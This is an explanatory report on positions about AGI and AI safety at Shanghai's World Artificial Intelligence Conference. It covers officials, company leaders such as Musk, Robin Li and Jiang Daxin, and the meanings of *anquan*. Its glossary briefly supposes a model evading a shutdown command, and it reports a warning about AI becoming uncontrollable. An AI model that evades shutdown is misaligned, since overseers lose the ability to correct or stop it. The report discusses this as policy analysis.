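# AGI ambitions and AI safety positions at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference

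## What the conference is and who speaks there

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) is an annual trade fair and congress in Shanghai. Chinese government bodies have hosted it since 2018, and it is the main public event of the country's AI industry. Since 2024 it has also been a diplomatic meeting, so its English title now adds "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance". Speakers include ministers, founders of young companies, directors of state-backed laboratories and Nobel laureates from abroad. Since 2023 some of them have discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and whether people could keep such systems safe.

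The value of a conference statement as evidence depends a good deal on who invited the speaker and why the speaker came. A premier's speech does not bind start-ups, and a founder's optimism about AGI is not state policy, so treating their statements as a single "Chinese position" would be misleading.

### Hosts and history

The conference grew out of industrial policy. In July 2017 the central government published its first dedicated AI strategy, the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Shanghai issued its own measures three months later. The city's action plan for 2019–2021 listed the conference among its platforms for attracting innovation resources from around the world, as Thome recounts in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026).

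Seven bodies hosted the first conference in September 2018: the state planning commission, the science and industry ministries, the internet regulator, two national academies and the Shanghai government. President Xi Jinping did not attend but sent a letter, which Li Qiang, then Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, read aloud. Vice Premier Liu He gave a speech, according to the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization's *President Xi Jinping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018). In 2020, when the pandemic had moved most of the event online, a lower-ranking official, Miao Wei of the industry ministry, spoke at the opening, according to the commission's *The Cloud Summit of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2020*.

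Li Qiang returned in 2024 as premier, the second-ranked official in the country, and again in 2025, when he proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. No official of that rank had attended before 2024, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the 2025 conference from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. Xi attended and spoke for the first time in July 2026. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization's *The World Artificial Intelligence Conference Opens in Shanghai* (2026) lists the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, among that year's guests.

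The list of hosts grew as the guests changed. Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2025) names ten hosts, with the Ministry of Foreign Affairs first, ahead of the planning commission and the technology ministries. The foreign ministry was not a host in 2018. At the close of the 2026 edition, Shanghai's vice-mayor, Chen Jie, called it "China's first high-level diplomatic event in the AI sector", according to China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

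### Main forum, plenaries, sub-forums and exhibition

The organisers described the 2025 programme as "1+1+2+10+N", meaning one opening ceremony with the main forum, one high-level governance meeting for governments, two plenary sessions, more than ten ministerial-level forums, and all other events.

The main forum is in effect an extension of the opening ceremony, and Concordia AI ranks it and the two plenaries as the conference's most authoritative sessions. An invitation to speak there means that the organisers are content to have someone heard alongside the country's leaders, not that the state agrees with everything the speaker says. In 2025 Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the party's Politburo on AI that April, warned in his main forum keynote that AI in charge of its own training could become impossible for humans to predict and control. The warning was his own,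 but people took note of it because of his recent access to the leadership.

The three plenaries in 2024 were titled "Global AI Governance", "Industrial Development" and "Scientific Frontiers". In 2025, a plenary dealt explicitly with safety for the first time. It was organised by the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that builds and tests advanced models, helped organise the other plenary, on science.

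Below these are more than a hundred sub-forums, and companies can host their own. In 2025, SenseTime, a Shanghai AI company, organised one on large models under the guidance of the organising committee. It is much easier for a chief executive to get a speaking slot at his own company's forum than one after the premier, even if press reports describe both simply as "at WAIC".

Concordia AI counted 15 forums on AI safety and governance in the 2024 programme and 16 in 2025, fewer than one in six of all forums. It runs one of these forums, so it has a stake in the subject, but its count hardly makes safety look prominent. Safety did gain status in 2025 through the plenary.

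Most visitors come for the exhibition. Liu reported in *AI Firms Parade Nearly 100 LLMs at China's Bigger-Than-Ever WAIC* (2024) that companies showed about 30 large language models there in 2023 and almost 100 in 2024. In its press release for 2025, the city promised "more than 40 AI foundation models", which looks like a steep fall but may only reflect stricter counting. All the other figures rose. The table draws on the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Commerce's *World AI conference in Shanghai breaks records* (2024), Zhu's *WAIC closes with record attendance, major AI announcements* (2025) and China Daily's closing report for 2026.

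| Year | Visitors | Companies | Products on show | Intended purchases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | over 300,000 | over 500 | over 1,500 | 15 billion yuan | Shanghai Municipal Commission of Commerce |
| 2025 | over 350,000 | over 800 | 3,000 | 16.2 billion yuan | Zhu |
| 2026 | over 400,000 | 1,117 | 4,486 | 20.36 billion yuan | China Daily |

The first edition had a little over 200 companies. The purchase figures count intended purchases, not completed sales, and the host city has a strong incentive to report high numbers.

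### What each kind of speaker has to gain

National and city officials want different things from the conference. The foreign ministry wants to use it to gather other countries around Chinese proposals. Its coordinator for AI affairs, Sun Xiaobo, described the conference as the basis of a platform for international cooperation, at a press conference that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in July 2026. This aim reflects an old worry that other powers might shut China out of international rule-making on AI. Chinese officials have voiced that worry repeatedly, as Sheehan notes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024). Shanghai's interest is more commercial. The city put its AI industry at 118 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2025, up 29 percent on the year before, and wants to double it. At the close of the 2026 conference, investors signed up to 32 projects in the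 city worth more than 40.9 billion yuan, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

Company leaders have the most complicated audience, made up of customers, investors, young engineers and officials. The chief technology officer of Midu, which builds models for government users, told Liu he spent a whole day of the 2024 event talking to potential buyers. The 2025 programme put more than 200 start-ups in front of more than 100 investment firms, and the 2026 edition had over 40 events for young engineers. One of the conference's hosts is the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Companies must file their models with the regulator before they can legally launch them in the country, and it decides whether those models may go on sale.

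Some of these companies also help pay for the event. The top-tier sponsors in 2023 were Alibaba, its financial affiliate Ant Group, Tencent, Huawei and SenseTime, according to Silicon UK's *US Firms Keep Low Profile At Shanghai AI Conference*. Alibaba and Huawei were also among the first partners to sign up for 2024, along with Baidu, China Mobile, the retailer JD and Tesla, according to SHINE's *Giant companies in first batch of WAIC 2024 partners* (2024).

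All this makes a company leader's remarks on AGI hard to interpret. A grand ambition may be a sincere forecast, but stating it also helps with hiring and fundraising, just as talking about practical applications helps with customers. Silence about catastrophe is even weaker evidence of what a leader believes. Sheehan observes that Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able than American ones to shape public debate on AI policy. A founder who leaves extreme risks out of a speech may think they are remote, or may think other people should discuss them.

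In China, the debate over AGI and AI safety is largely among scientists, who fill the government's advisory bodies. Those who run state-backed laboratories can gain money and influence over policy from a prominent speech. At the 2024 conference, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a report, written with a group of policy advisers, that urged governments to treat the results of safety research as a public good and fund them accordingly. The laboratory is one of the country's most prolific producers of such research, so it stood to benefit, though that does not make its argument wrong. The scientists also disagree with one another. In 2024 Gao Wen, who directs another large laboratory, called AGI a distant possibility, while Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wanted research to shift urgently towards safety.

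University professors such as Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, sided with Zhou. They are more independent of the state than a laboratory director is, but not entirely independent. Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that CnAISDA gives a platform to both Yao and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council.

The conference gives foreign guests access to senior officials. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, met Shanghai's party secretary, a member of the Politburo, just before the 2025 conference. Other guests have a business to look after, as Elon Musk did with Tesla. The hosts get prestige in return, but fewer famous American names have been taking part. Zhu reported in *AI leaders and applications to star at AI conference in Shanghai* that Google and Microsoft were among the first strategic partners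 in 2018. By 2023 the chipmaker Qualcomm was the only American sponsor, and only in the second tier. Thome found none of the best-known Western technologists of earlier years at the 2026 edition, whose 432 foreign speakers came more from the governments of developing countries and the UN.

### The terms they use

AGI has no agreed definition, and speakers in Shanghai use the term to mean different things, so the rough definition above is only a starting point. The other terms have more settled meanings. A *foundation model* is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, are the main type. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it includes change as newer ones overtake them.

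An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes its parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine its output. Anyone can then download, run and change the model, including by removing its safeguards. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes such models from open source in the strict sense, which also requires things like code and documentation, and a licence to use them for any purpose. In everyday speech, people often call both "open source".

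*Alignment* means training a model to pursue the goals and values its developers intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that in practice researchers now concentrate on how a model behaves rather than on what it values. Control, which is separate from alignment, means watching a finished system and stepping in when it goes wrong.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Definitions differ on how severe the situation must be. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives two. The International AI Safety Report requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for AI developers refers to people losing the ability to "reliably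 direct, modify, or shut down a model". A model that evaded a shutdown command for an hour before engineers stopped it would plausibly meet only the European definition.

### Safety, security and *anquan*

The hardest word to interpret is a common one, *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". Only the context shows which a speaker means. For years, senior party leaders repeated the phrase "ensure AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable". This could be about safety, meaning that developers should build systems that do not cause disasters and that people can always switch off, or about security, meaning that the country should protect its AI from hackers and foreign suppliers and keep the technology in the state's hands. "Controllable" also means something different in each reading. Sheehan judged that leaders had mostly meant something close to security.

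A third reading of *anquan*, and the one that matters most for companies, is control of what a model is allowed to say. In March 2025 the internet regulator released AI *anquan* standards that require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values" are listed first. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports that ten of the 17 companies that had signed a voluntary AI *anquan* pledge three months earlier contributed to these standards, and concludes that the pledge, too, probably puts political security first.

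That may go too far. In September 2025 two bodies under the same regulator published a framework on AI *anquan* that covers political content and job losses, but also AI assistance with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control. Sheehan and Singer, in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), take this as a sign that official concern has widened. The two readings are partly compatible, because Sheehan and Singer also say that political content has been the main reason for China's *binding* AI rules, and the framework is not binding. So a company could sincerely promise *anquan* while thinking mainly of the content filter its product must pass.

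The surrounding text sometimes shows what *anquan* means. In July 2024, the party leadership called for AI *anquan* oversight in a passage about disaster relief, food and drug safety and biological hazards, and addressed online content elsewhere, so Sheehan could rule out censorship as the meaning. Titles are less helpful. Concordia AI translates the name of the 2025 plenary as "Development and Safety", while Shanghai's own English press release uses "development security". Yu Xiaohui, who heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the government-affiliated think tank that runs the companies' pledge, spoke at the plenary. He warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. His example shows what he meant by *anquan*, but not what the companies that signed the pledge meant.

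## Elon Musk's 2023 video address and the first display of Chinese large models

The 2023 conference, which opened on 6 July, was the first since the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT seven months earlier. Chinese companies had spent those months catching up. Baidu began invitation-only tests of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March, and Alibaba, the speech-technology company iFlytek and the start-up Zhipu followed with their own models. By early July Chinese organisations had released more than 80 models with at least a billion parameters, as Li reported in *WAIC 2023 gets underway in Shanghai, spotlighting homegrown AIGC* (2023). The exhibition had a separate area for the 30-odd models on show, including those from Huawei, SenseTime, JD, and Tsinghua and Fudan universities. Google and Tesla also showed products. OpenAI did not attend, as Business Insider noted in *Elon Musk praises China's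 AI developments at state-backed conference* (2023).

Most of this was still a preview. The internet regulator had not yet licensed any generative AI products, according to DailyAI (2023). Local officials worried about how far China trailed the United States. Yu Linwei, deputy head of Shanghai's Xuhui district, told the conference that if China did not produce its own general-purpose language model in the second half of the year, it might lose sight even of the American "taillights", according to China Daily's *Country to boost policies, develop national standards for LLM technology*.

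AGI appeared in the title of one of the themed exhibitions, "Towards General Artificial Intelligence". In its advance briefing, the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality said the themed exhibitions were about innovation and the layout of industrial clusters. The title sounds bolder in English than in Chinese. The word *tongyong* (通用, "general-purpose") is part of the usual Chinese term for AGI, but the AI industry also uses it for any large model not built for a single sector. Much of the 2023 argument over "general" models was therefore about products rather than machines that match human abilities.

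### What Musk said

*Elon Musk says he has faith in China's ability to develop AI* (Qu and Cao, 2023) reports that Musk addressed the opening ceremony in an eight-minute video. He spoke as chief executive of Tesla, which makes cars in Shanghai. The fullest account of the speech is *浪潮翻涌，握住未来发展“金钥匙”* (2023), in Wen Hui Bao, an official Shanghai daily.

Musk's broadest point was that people account for a shrinking share of all the thinking done on Earth, because the computing power of machines is exploding and that of human brains is not. He called this one of the deepest changes humanity has gone through. He expected robots to outnumber people one day and to raise productivity enormously. In the version TMTPost published in *Musk Says Tesla's Full Self-Driving Tech Available By Yearend* (2023), he said this would leave nothing scarce. He added that people needed to take care that robots really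 benefited them. Tesla was developing a humanoid robot, Optimus, for dull and dangerous work.

Musk said Tesla would probably reach level four or five self-driving later that year, though he called the date speculation. The industry's scale runs from zero, fully manual, to five, and a level-four car needs no human help in most circumstances. TechNode (2023) pointed out that he had missed his earlier predicted dates, and he missed this one too, as Tesla's system still needed a driver to supervise it at the end of 2023. He argued that a self-driving car could be in use for 50 to 60 hours a week, compared with 10 to 12 for an ordinary car, and he offered to license the technology to other carmakers.

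Musk's warning was about AGI, which he distinguished from cars and robots. He described it as a computer intelligence smarter than all humans, a much higher bar than the usual rough definition and closer to what others call superintelligence. He said that Tesla was not working on AGI, but that it deserved attention and regulation because a system running on hundreds of thousands or even millions of advanced computers would be more capable than people and would carry risks. *WAIC 2023 gets underway in Shanghai* (He, 2023) quotes him in English as saying that a very positive future was possible but that there was "some chance of a negative future", which people should do everything they could to prevent.

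Musk's warning was serious but lacked detail. In the published accounts, he does not explain how such a system would escape control, who should regulate it, or what a regulator should forbid. He did distinguish the ordinary risks of a product from the risks of a system that outthinks everyone, which few other speakers did that week.

Musk then said he had long admired the talent and drive of people in China, and that the country would be "great at anything it puts its mind to", including AI. Qu and Cao observed that he did not directly mention the American export controls that were keeping advanced chips from Chinese developers. He was on good terms with the Chinese government, and on a visit in May he had met several senior officials, including the foreign minister, Qin Gang.

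Musk gave similar warnings elsewhere. A week after the speech he said he had stressed the importance of regulating AI in recent talks with senior Chinese officials, according to DW's *马斯克：xAI将与推特、特斯拉密切合作* (2023). In September he told American senators that AI could do great good but could also destroy civilisation, as Edgerton reported in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (2023). Although he had given the clearest warning about AGI on the main stage in Shanghai, he was not asking anyone to stop. Six days after the speech he announced his own AI company, xAI, as Pastis recounted in *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.'* (2023). He said that week that it aimed to build a "good AGI" as an alternative to those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

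### Whether the praise displaced the warning

Chinese state media reported the warning. China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, covered both the risk and the praise in He's report on the day of the speech. Wen Hui Bao, a Chinese-language newspaper for general readers, printed the passage on machines smarter than all humans. But its headline was Musk's remark that China succeeds once it makes up its mind to do something, and the article covered robots and cars before AGI.

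Other official outlets left out both. *世界人工智能大会(WAIC 2023)开幕 合力打造全球顶尖人工智能盛会* (Huanqiu, 2023), from a state-run news site, covered the growing gap between machine and human computing power and called the present a critical time for civilisation, but mentioned no danger. The city's own English report, *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai* (Information Office of Shanghai Municipality, 2023), covered only robots and self-driving. Two weeks later, a China Daily feature about robots, *Automatons, for the people, shine at conference* (Wang, 2023), repeated only the speech's predictions of abundance and of robots outnumbering people.

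Chinese business media were the least consistent. TMTPost put self-driving in its headline and the superintelligence passage further down. *WAIC 2023*, She's (2023) report for the business site Jiemian, quoted the line about a negative future and left out the compliments. Li's report for a business daily is the clearest case of the warning being omitted. Its English text has the same sentence on civilisation and self-driving, word for word, as He's report of the day before, and then goes straight to the praise. He's report had a passage on risk and regulation between the two, which both the English and Chinese halves of Li's report leave out. An editor may have thought that the passage did not belong in a piece about the industry. Political caution is a poor explanation, since a state newspaper had already printed it.

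| Report | Outlet | Warning about advanced AI | Praise of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | state or official | yes | yes |
| Wen Hui Bao | state or official | yes | yes |
| Huanqiu | state or official | no | no |
| Information Office of Shanghai Municipality | state or official | no | no |
| Wang | state or official | no | no |
| TMTPost | Chinese business or technology | yes | yes |
| Li | Chinese business or technology | no | yes |
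| She | Chinese business or technology | yes | no |
| TechNode | Chinese business or technology | no | yes |
| Business Insider | outside mainland China | no | yes |
| mashdigi | outside mainland China | yes | no |

Coverage outside the mainland focused mainly on Musk's relations with Beijing. Business Insider reported only his praise for China, alongside the news that Huawei and SenseTime, both under American sanctions, were sponsoring the event. Qu and Cao, in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, also led with his faith in China but quoted his caution about robots. Only the Taiwanese technology site mashdigi led with regulation, in *Elon Musk once again called for greater regulation of artificial intelligence technology*.

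The praise displaced the warning in some headlines and in three of the eleven reports in the table, but none of those three came from a state or official outlet. State and official outlets favored robots and cars over both the warning and the praise. Eleven reports are a small sample, and some are only a few paragraphs long, but they are enough to rule out the claim that official media kept the praise and cut the warning.

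### What Chinese company leaders said

Musk had also spoken at the conference in 2019, when he discussed the future of AI on stage with Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. Musk argued that people underestimate how far machines will surpass them, and Ma replied that he was optimistic and did not see AI as a threat. There was no such exchange in 2023, when Musk spoke by video and the Chinese executives who followed him talked mostly about customers.

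Wen Hui Bao's *熬夜分析市场的事，就交给大模型吧* (2023) divided the industry into two camps, one that believed ChatGPT might have opened a path to AGI and another that thought AI would prove its value in particular uses and that it was too early to talk about AGI. It placed most of the opening day's speakers in the second camp.

In his speech, Huawei's rotating chairman, Ken Hu (Hu Houkun), applied an old Chinese maxim about self-cultivation to AI models, that one should read ten thousand books and travel ten thousand miles. Reading meant training a model on vast amounts of data. Travelling meant applying it in real industries and making it specialised, which Hu thought was what mattered now. He said that Huawei's Pangu models already supported more than 400 uses in over ten industries, from coal mining to banking, and that one of them could forecast a week of global weather in seconds. Huawei also sells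 the computing power that such models run on, so a strategy of many models for many industries suited it well.

Tencent and Baidu made much the same case. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, said that a general-purpose model could solve 70 to 80 percent of the problems in a hundred settings but might not fully meet a company's needs in any one of them. He proposed a smaller model fitted to the client's own data. Baidu's chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, compared his company to a chip foundry, saying it would make models to order for businesses without the money or skill to build their own. The problems the two men discussed were errors, leaked data and high costs.

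Tang Xiao'ou, the founder of SenseTime, gave a keynote called "Hello, Shanghai" at the opening ceremony. Yicai Global (2023) introduced him as the company's founder, while Huanqiu and Wen Hui Bao presented him as a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. He spoke more like a professor, describing his team's recent work, including a prize-winning computer vision paper and a model that reconstructs an entire city in three dimensions. He came closest to discussing the fear of AI when he joked that he liked to listen to *xiangsheng*, traditional comic dialogue, before going to sleep, and wondered each time how a machine could ever surpass such an entertaining soul. He didn't believe one could. Wen Hui Bao offered this to its readers as comfort for "AI phobia". Taken seriously, the joke contradicts the premise of Musk's warning, that machines will outdo people, and Tang didn't address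 what to do if they did. He died that December, and others spoke for SenseTime at later conferences.

None of the Chinese company leaders quoted in these reports warned of severe risk or named AGI as his company's goal, though the reports may have left out passing remarks. Two founders came somewhat closer to the subject. Yu Kai of Horizon Robotics, which makes chips for cars, discussed AGI with Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, but the press reported only LeCun's side of the conversation. Yang Zhilin, who had recently founded Moonshot AI, spoke about research and asked whether a model could keep a memory from one conversation to the next.

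The foreign guests did not side with Musk either. LeCun said that he disliked the term AGI because all intelligence, including human intelligence, is specialised, and that models trained only on text could not plan or understand the physical world. David Holz, founder of the image generator Midjourney, did not expect strong AI soon and thought that people who worried too much would miss opportunities. LeCun opposed strict regulation and held that open source was the only way to make AI safe in the long run. But he also gave a more detailed account of safety than any Chinese executive in these reports. He said that developers should build in goals such as honesty and obedience, and begin in a closed test environment with a system about as clever as a rat, making it more capable only after they had taught it to behave.

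Chinese scientists used the word AGI more readily than the executives did. Zhang Bo, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, said that ChatGPT showed "sparks" of AGI because it converses much as people do and is not confined to one subject. He would not call it AGI, since it had managed this only in language. He also complained that it was unreliable. When he asked it for the words of his university's anthem, it made them up, and after he corrected it, it made up more each time he asked again. He wanted China to develop AI that was *anquan*, trustworthy, controllable and reliable, by which he mainly meant that its answers should be correct.

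One sub-forum did have both AGI and risk in its title, but its speakers were mainly concerned with shortages that could leave China with too little AI. Wen Hui Bao's *算法创新算力突围孕育新范式* (2023) reports that Dai Qionghai, also of Tsinghua, called computing power the biggest bottleneck in AI and asked whether the planet could bear the electricity that large models would use. His colleague Wang Yu estimated that giving everyone in China a large model would take at least a thousand times the computing power the country had.

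### The standards group

On 7 July China's standards authorities announced a task force, led jointly by several developers, to draft the first national standards for testing large models. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, part of the industry ministry, named Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and the cybersecurity company 360 as leaders. *Large scale model testing standard set for China* (Wang, 2023) also lists iFlytek and the state-owned operator China Mobile as joint leaders, under the overall direction of a Shanghai AI innovation centre. Work on the standards had begun in May.

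A testing standard sets out what to measure in a model and how, so that buyers and regulators can compare products. Developers have the most to gain from a favourable test, which gives them an interest in helping to write the standard. Wu Tian, a Baidu vice-president, told China Daily that her company would take an active part in the "top-level design" of the standards, alongside its work on putting models to use in industry.

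Safety had a modest place in the plan. *Baidu, Huawei, and Alibaba to Spearhead China's Effort* (Liao, 2023) reports that the leaders were to propose research themes in areas such as software and hardware, key technologies and industrial applications. Members had to show expertise in large models and know the relevant laws and standards. The published descriptions do not mention loss of control or help with building weapons. DailyAI thought the group was meant to limit key risks and to make products reflect the state's political values. The second aim was official policy, since the draft rules for generative AI required products to follow "core socialist values". But those rules came from the internet regulator, while the task force worked under the standards authorities. Its stated purpose was the healthy development of the industry, so safety here mostly meant product reliability.

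Two other efforts at the conference came closer to safety testing. A day earlier, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had opened a centre for testing and verifying large models. In the exhibition hall, Ant Group showed a tool that generated large numbers of hostile questions to find a model's weak points. Both could have been used to look for dangerous abilities, but in July 2023 the more pressing use was preparing chatbots for the market.

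Risk became more prominent in the standards work over the next two years. In July 2024 the industry ministry proposed at least 50 sets of AI standards by 2026, covering subjects that included safety and governance, according to the South China Morning Post. That December it set up a 41-member committee whose responsibilities included AI risk management, with members from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, according to TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI standardization technical committee* (2024). At the 2023 conference the electronics institute had promised a national standard for large models "soon". Several came out in 2025, according to Coinlive, covering general requirements, evaluation methods and the maturity of a provider's services.

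## Baidu, StepFun and SenseTime in 2024: applications first or a route to AGI

At the 2024 conference, held from 4 to 6 July, each of the previous year's two camps had a company leader to argue its case. Wang's *Multimodal LLMs pursuing AGI now* (2024) gives an official count of more than 330 large language models in China by then. Robin Li of Baidu, who spoke for the larger camp that preferred to talk about customers, thought that was far too many. Jiang Daxin of the start-up StepFun argued for a path to AGI and thought that models were still far too small.

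### Robin Li's case for applications

Li Yanhong, the founder and head of the search company Baidu, spoke at the plenary on industrial development on the evening of 4 July. He granted that the "war of a hundred models", the rush of Chinese companies to train their own, had made China better able to catch up with the most advanced foreign systems. But he said it had also wasted a great deal of society's resources, especially computing power, Wen Hui Bao reported. He told developers to compete over applications instead of models, using the word *juan* (卷), slang for exhausting, cut-throat competition. In *Baidu CEO slams China's 'War of a Hundred Models' as resource-wasting*, Chen quotes him asking who benefited from all the announcements.

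Li used the term "super application trap" for the habit of judging an AI product by its daily active users, ideally a billion of them. The industry had learned this habit in the smartphone era, when the great successes were single apps with enormous audiences. Li thought that people who expected AI to succeed in the same way would wait for one huge hit and overlook the value in front of them. A "super capable" application, in his sense, might have few users but would bring a large gain to the industry or task it served. He believed that such gains would add up to more than the mobile internet had been worth.

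His main example came from parcel delivery. Sina Tech's *Li Yanhong* (2024) reports that courier companies using Baidu's Ernie model let customers place an order with a single picture or sentence, which cut ordering time from more than three minutes to 19 seconds. The model also handled over 90 percent of after-sales problems. Inside Baidu, AI generated about 30 percent of the code, and programmers kept just over 44 percent of what the coding tool suggested.

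Li also said that calls to Ernie had risen from 200 million to 500 million a day in two months, which he took as proof of real demand. *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech* (Liu Jia, 2024) gives the figure as 500 million daily users, the measure Li was telling people to distrust. But Sina Tech and Chen both report calls or requests, and a single business customer can make many of those. All of these figures are Baidu's own. The number of calls is the weakest evidence among them, because it shows that customers use a model but not how they benefit from it.

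Li was most optimistic about agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps rather than just answer a question. He called them the easiest kind of AI application to develop and expected more than a million of them, in fields from medicine to farming. This fits the rest of his argument, because if the value of AI lies in a huge number of specialised jobs, the industry needs a cheap way to build products for them. Eric Jing (Jing Xiandong), the head of Ant Group, gave a more technical reason for the same preference. He said general models lack specialist knowledge of particular trades, handle complex decisions badly, and can hold a conversation but can't really collaborate with people. Ant was trying to fix this with a store of specialist knowledge that served as a textbook for the model, and a procedure that copied how human experts reason.

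The published accounts of Li's speech do not quote him on AGI, but his claim that a foundation model without applications is worthless fairly clearly implies that AGI would be worth only what people managed to do with it. By the same reasoning, a company that uses scarce computing power to get closer to AGI, with no users to show for it, is wasting that power. The argument still allows that AGI is possible and that better models matter. Li himself tied his hopes for agents to the growing strength of the models underneath them. Baidu was also interested in AGI. Three weeks earlier, its chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, had told a conference in Beijing that the breadth of large models was driving AGI forward, according to Baidu Tech Salon's *Why Large Models Signal the Dawn of General AI*.

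Li's only reported remark on safety came in an attack on open models. He said developers who download one get only a pile of parameters and must still do their own fine-tuning and "security alignment". The phrase is presumably a translation of *anquan* alignment, which in the industry usually means training a model to refuse harmful or forbidden requests. Li was treating it as extra work for the customer. He added that an open model needs more parameters to match a closed one, so it is slower and more expensive to run, and that a customer who modifies it misses out on later upgrades.

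Baidu sold a closed model, so Li's arguments also promoted its product. TechNode's *Open source models make little sense, says Baidu CEO* (2024) reports an internal memo from that April in which Li said that being closed "allows us to make money", which in turn attracts talent and computing power. His complaint about the number of models suited Baidu too, since it already had one and he wanted its competitors to stop building theirs.

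Li's self-interest doesn't make him wrong, but Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu, raised a better objection. He said that large models give machines a new, humanlike ability to think and are more than an improved kind of tool. If that is right, Li's ranking of applications above models doesn't hold, because the strength of the model determines which applications are possible. A courier company can save three minutes an order with a mediocre model, but an agent that does a week of an engineer's work has to wait for a much better one, however well the product is designed.

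### StepFun's route to AGI

Jiang, a Microsoft veteran, founded StepFun in Shanghai in April 2023. At the conference he launched three models and presented them as steps towards AGI. Pandaily's *StepFun Releases Three Large Models of the Step Series* reports that he called a trillion parameters the "basic threshold" for AGI and said multimodal models, which handle images, sound and video as well as text, were "the only way" to reach it.

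StepFun built Step-2, a language model with a trillion parameters, to meet the requirement of size. The model uses a *mixture of experts* design, which divides much of the network into many smaller parts and activates only a few of them for each word or fragment of a word. A developer can therefore make the model much larger, so that it can store more, without a matching rise in the cost of running it. However, such a model does much less computation on each word than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. StepFun said that Step-2 approached GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of the year before, in areas such as mathematics, logic and programming. At a side event on 6 July, Jiang predicted that language models would eventually reach hundreds of trillions of parameters, according to The Star's *Chinese AI can benefit from bigger models, more data, says startup founder* (2024).

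Jiang thought size alone would not be enough, because AGI also needs a *world model*, an internal picture of its surroundings that a system builds from images and other data. StepFun's Step-1.5V interpreted images and video, and its Step-1X generated images. As a step towards a world model, Jiang wanted to combine the two abilities in a single model. The idea is that a system that can both recognise a scene and generate a plausible one must have learned something about how the world works. This would also address LeCun's complaint the year before about models trained only on text.

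Underneath the plan lies an assumption about *scaling laws*. Researchers have found that a language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as its developers increase its parameters, its training data and the computing power they spend on it. The relation is a power law. For size alone it has roughly the form

L = C / N^α

where L is the error, N the number of parameters, and C and α constants that researchers fit to experiments. Suppose that α is 0.07. Making the model ten times larger then cuts the error by about 15 percent, and making it a hundred times larger cuts it by about 28 percent. Progress continues, but each further gain costs ten times as much as the last, and it happens only if the data and computing power grow as well.

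As evidence, Jiang cited the improvement from one GPT model to the next and the huge sums that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were spending on computing centres. The improvement is reasonable evidence, at least for the model sizes that OpenAI had already tried, but the spending shows only that other companies were making the same bet.

The scaling laws describe a smooth curve with no threshold at a trillion parameters, which undermines Jiang's argument. They also describe only how well a model predicts text, so a claim about AGI needs a separate argument. The reports of Jiang's remarks include neither such an argument nor a definition of AGI that could be used to judge whether StepFun had reached it. A trillion parameters was the size of the model he was launching, though the figure may also have been a rough guess based on the largest models of the day.

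Other Chinese start-up founders also disagreed about this. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI regarded the scaling law as a fundamental principle for reaching AGI. Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan Intelligence thought scaling was not enough and AGI would require a change of paradigm, according to Chen.

Jiang admitted that the supply of data and skilled people, along with doubts about the return on investment, could slow scaling. These obstacles affect how fast a company can reach AGI, not whether it could keep such a system under control. The reports summarize his remarks, so he may have talked about control too.

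### What the dispute was about

Jiang's StepFun already had a consumer chatbot and an AI companion app, and Li's Baidu kept training models, so the two men had more in common than their slogans suggest. They disagreed about what was holding the industry back. Li thought the models were already good enough for a great deal of work that nobody was yet using them for, while Jiang thought the models themselves were the limit. Li could cite China's shortage of advanced chips as a reason not to waste them on a hundred similar models, and Jiang could cite it as a handicap that a serious developer would have to overcome.

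Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business and directs Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, thought both were right. He told the conference that applications were not yet good enough for the available models, nor models for the available computing power. On this view, a company had plenty to improve at either level and would choose between them based on its money and customers.

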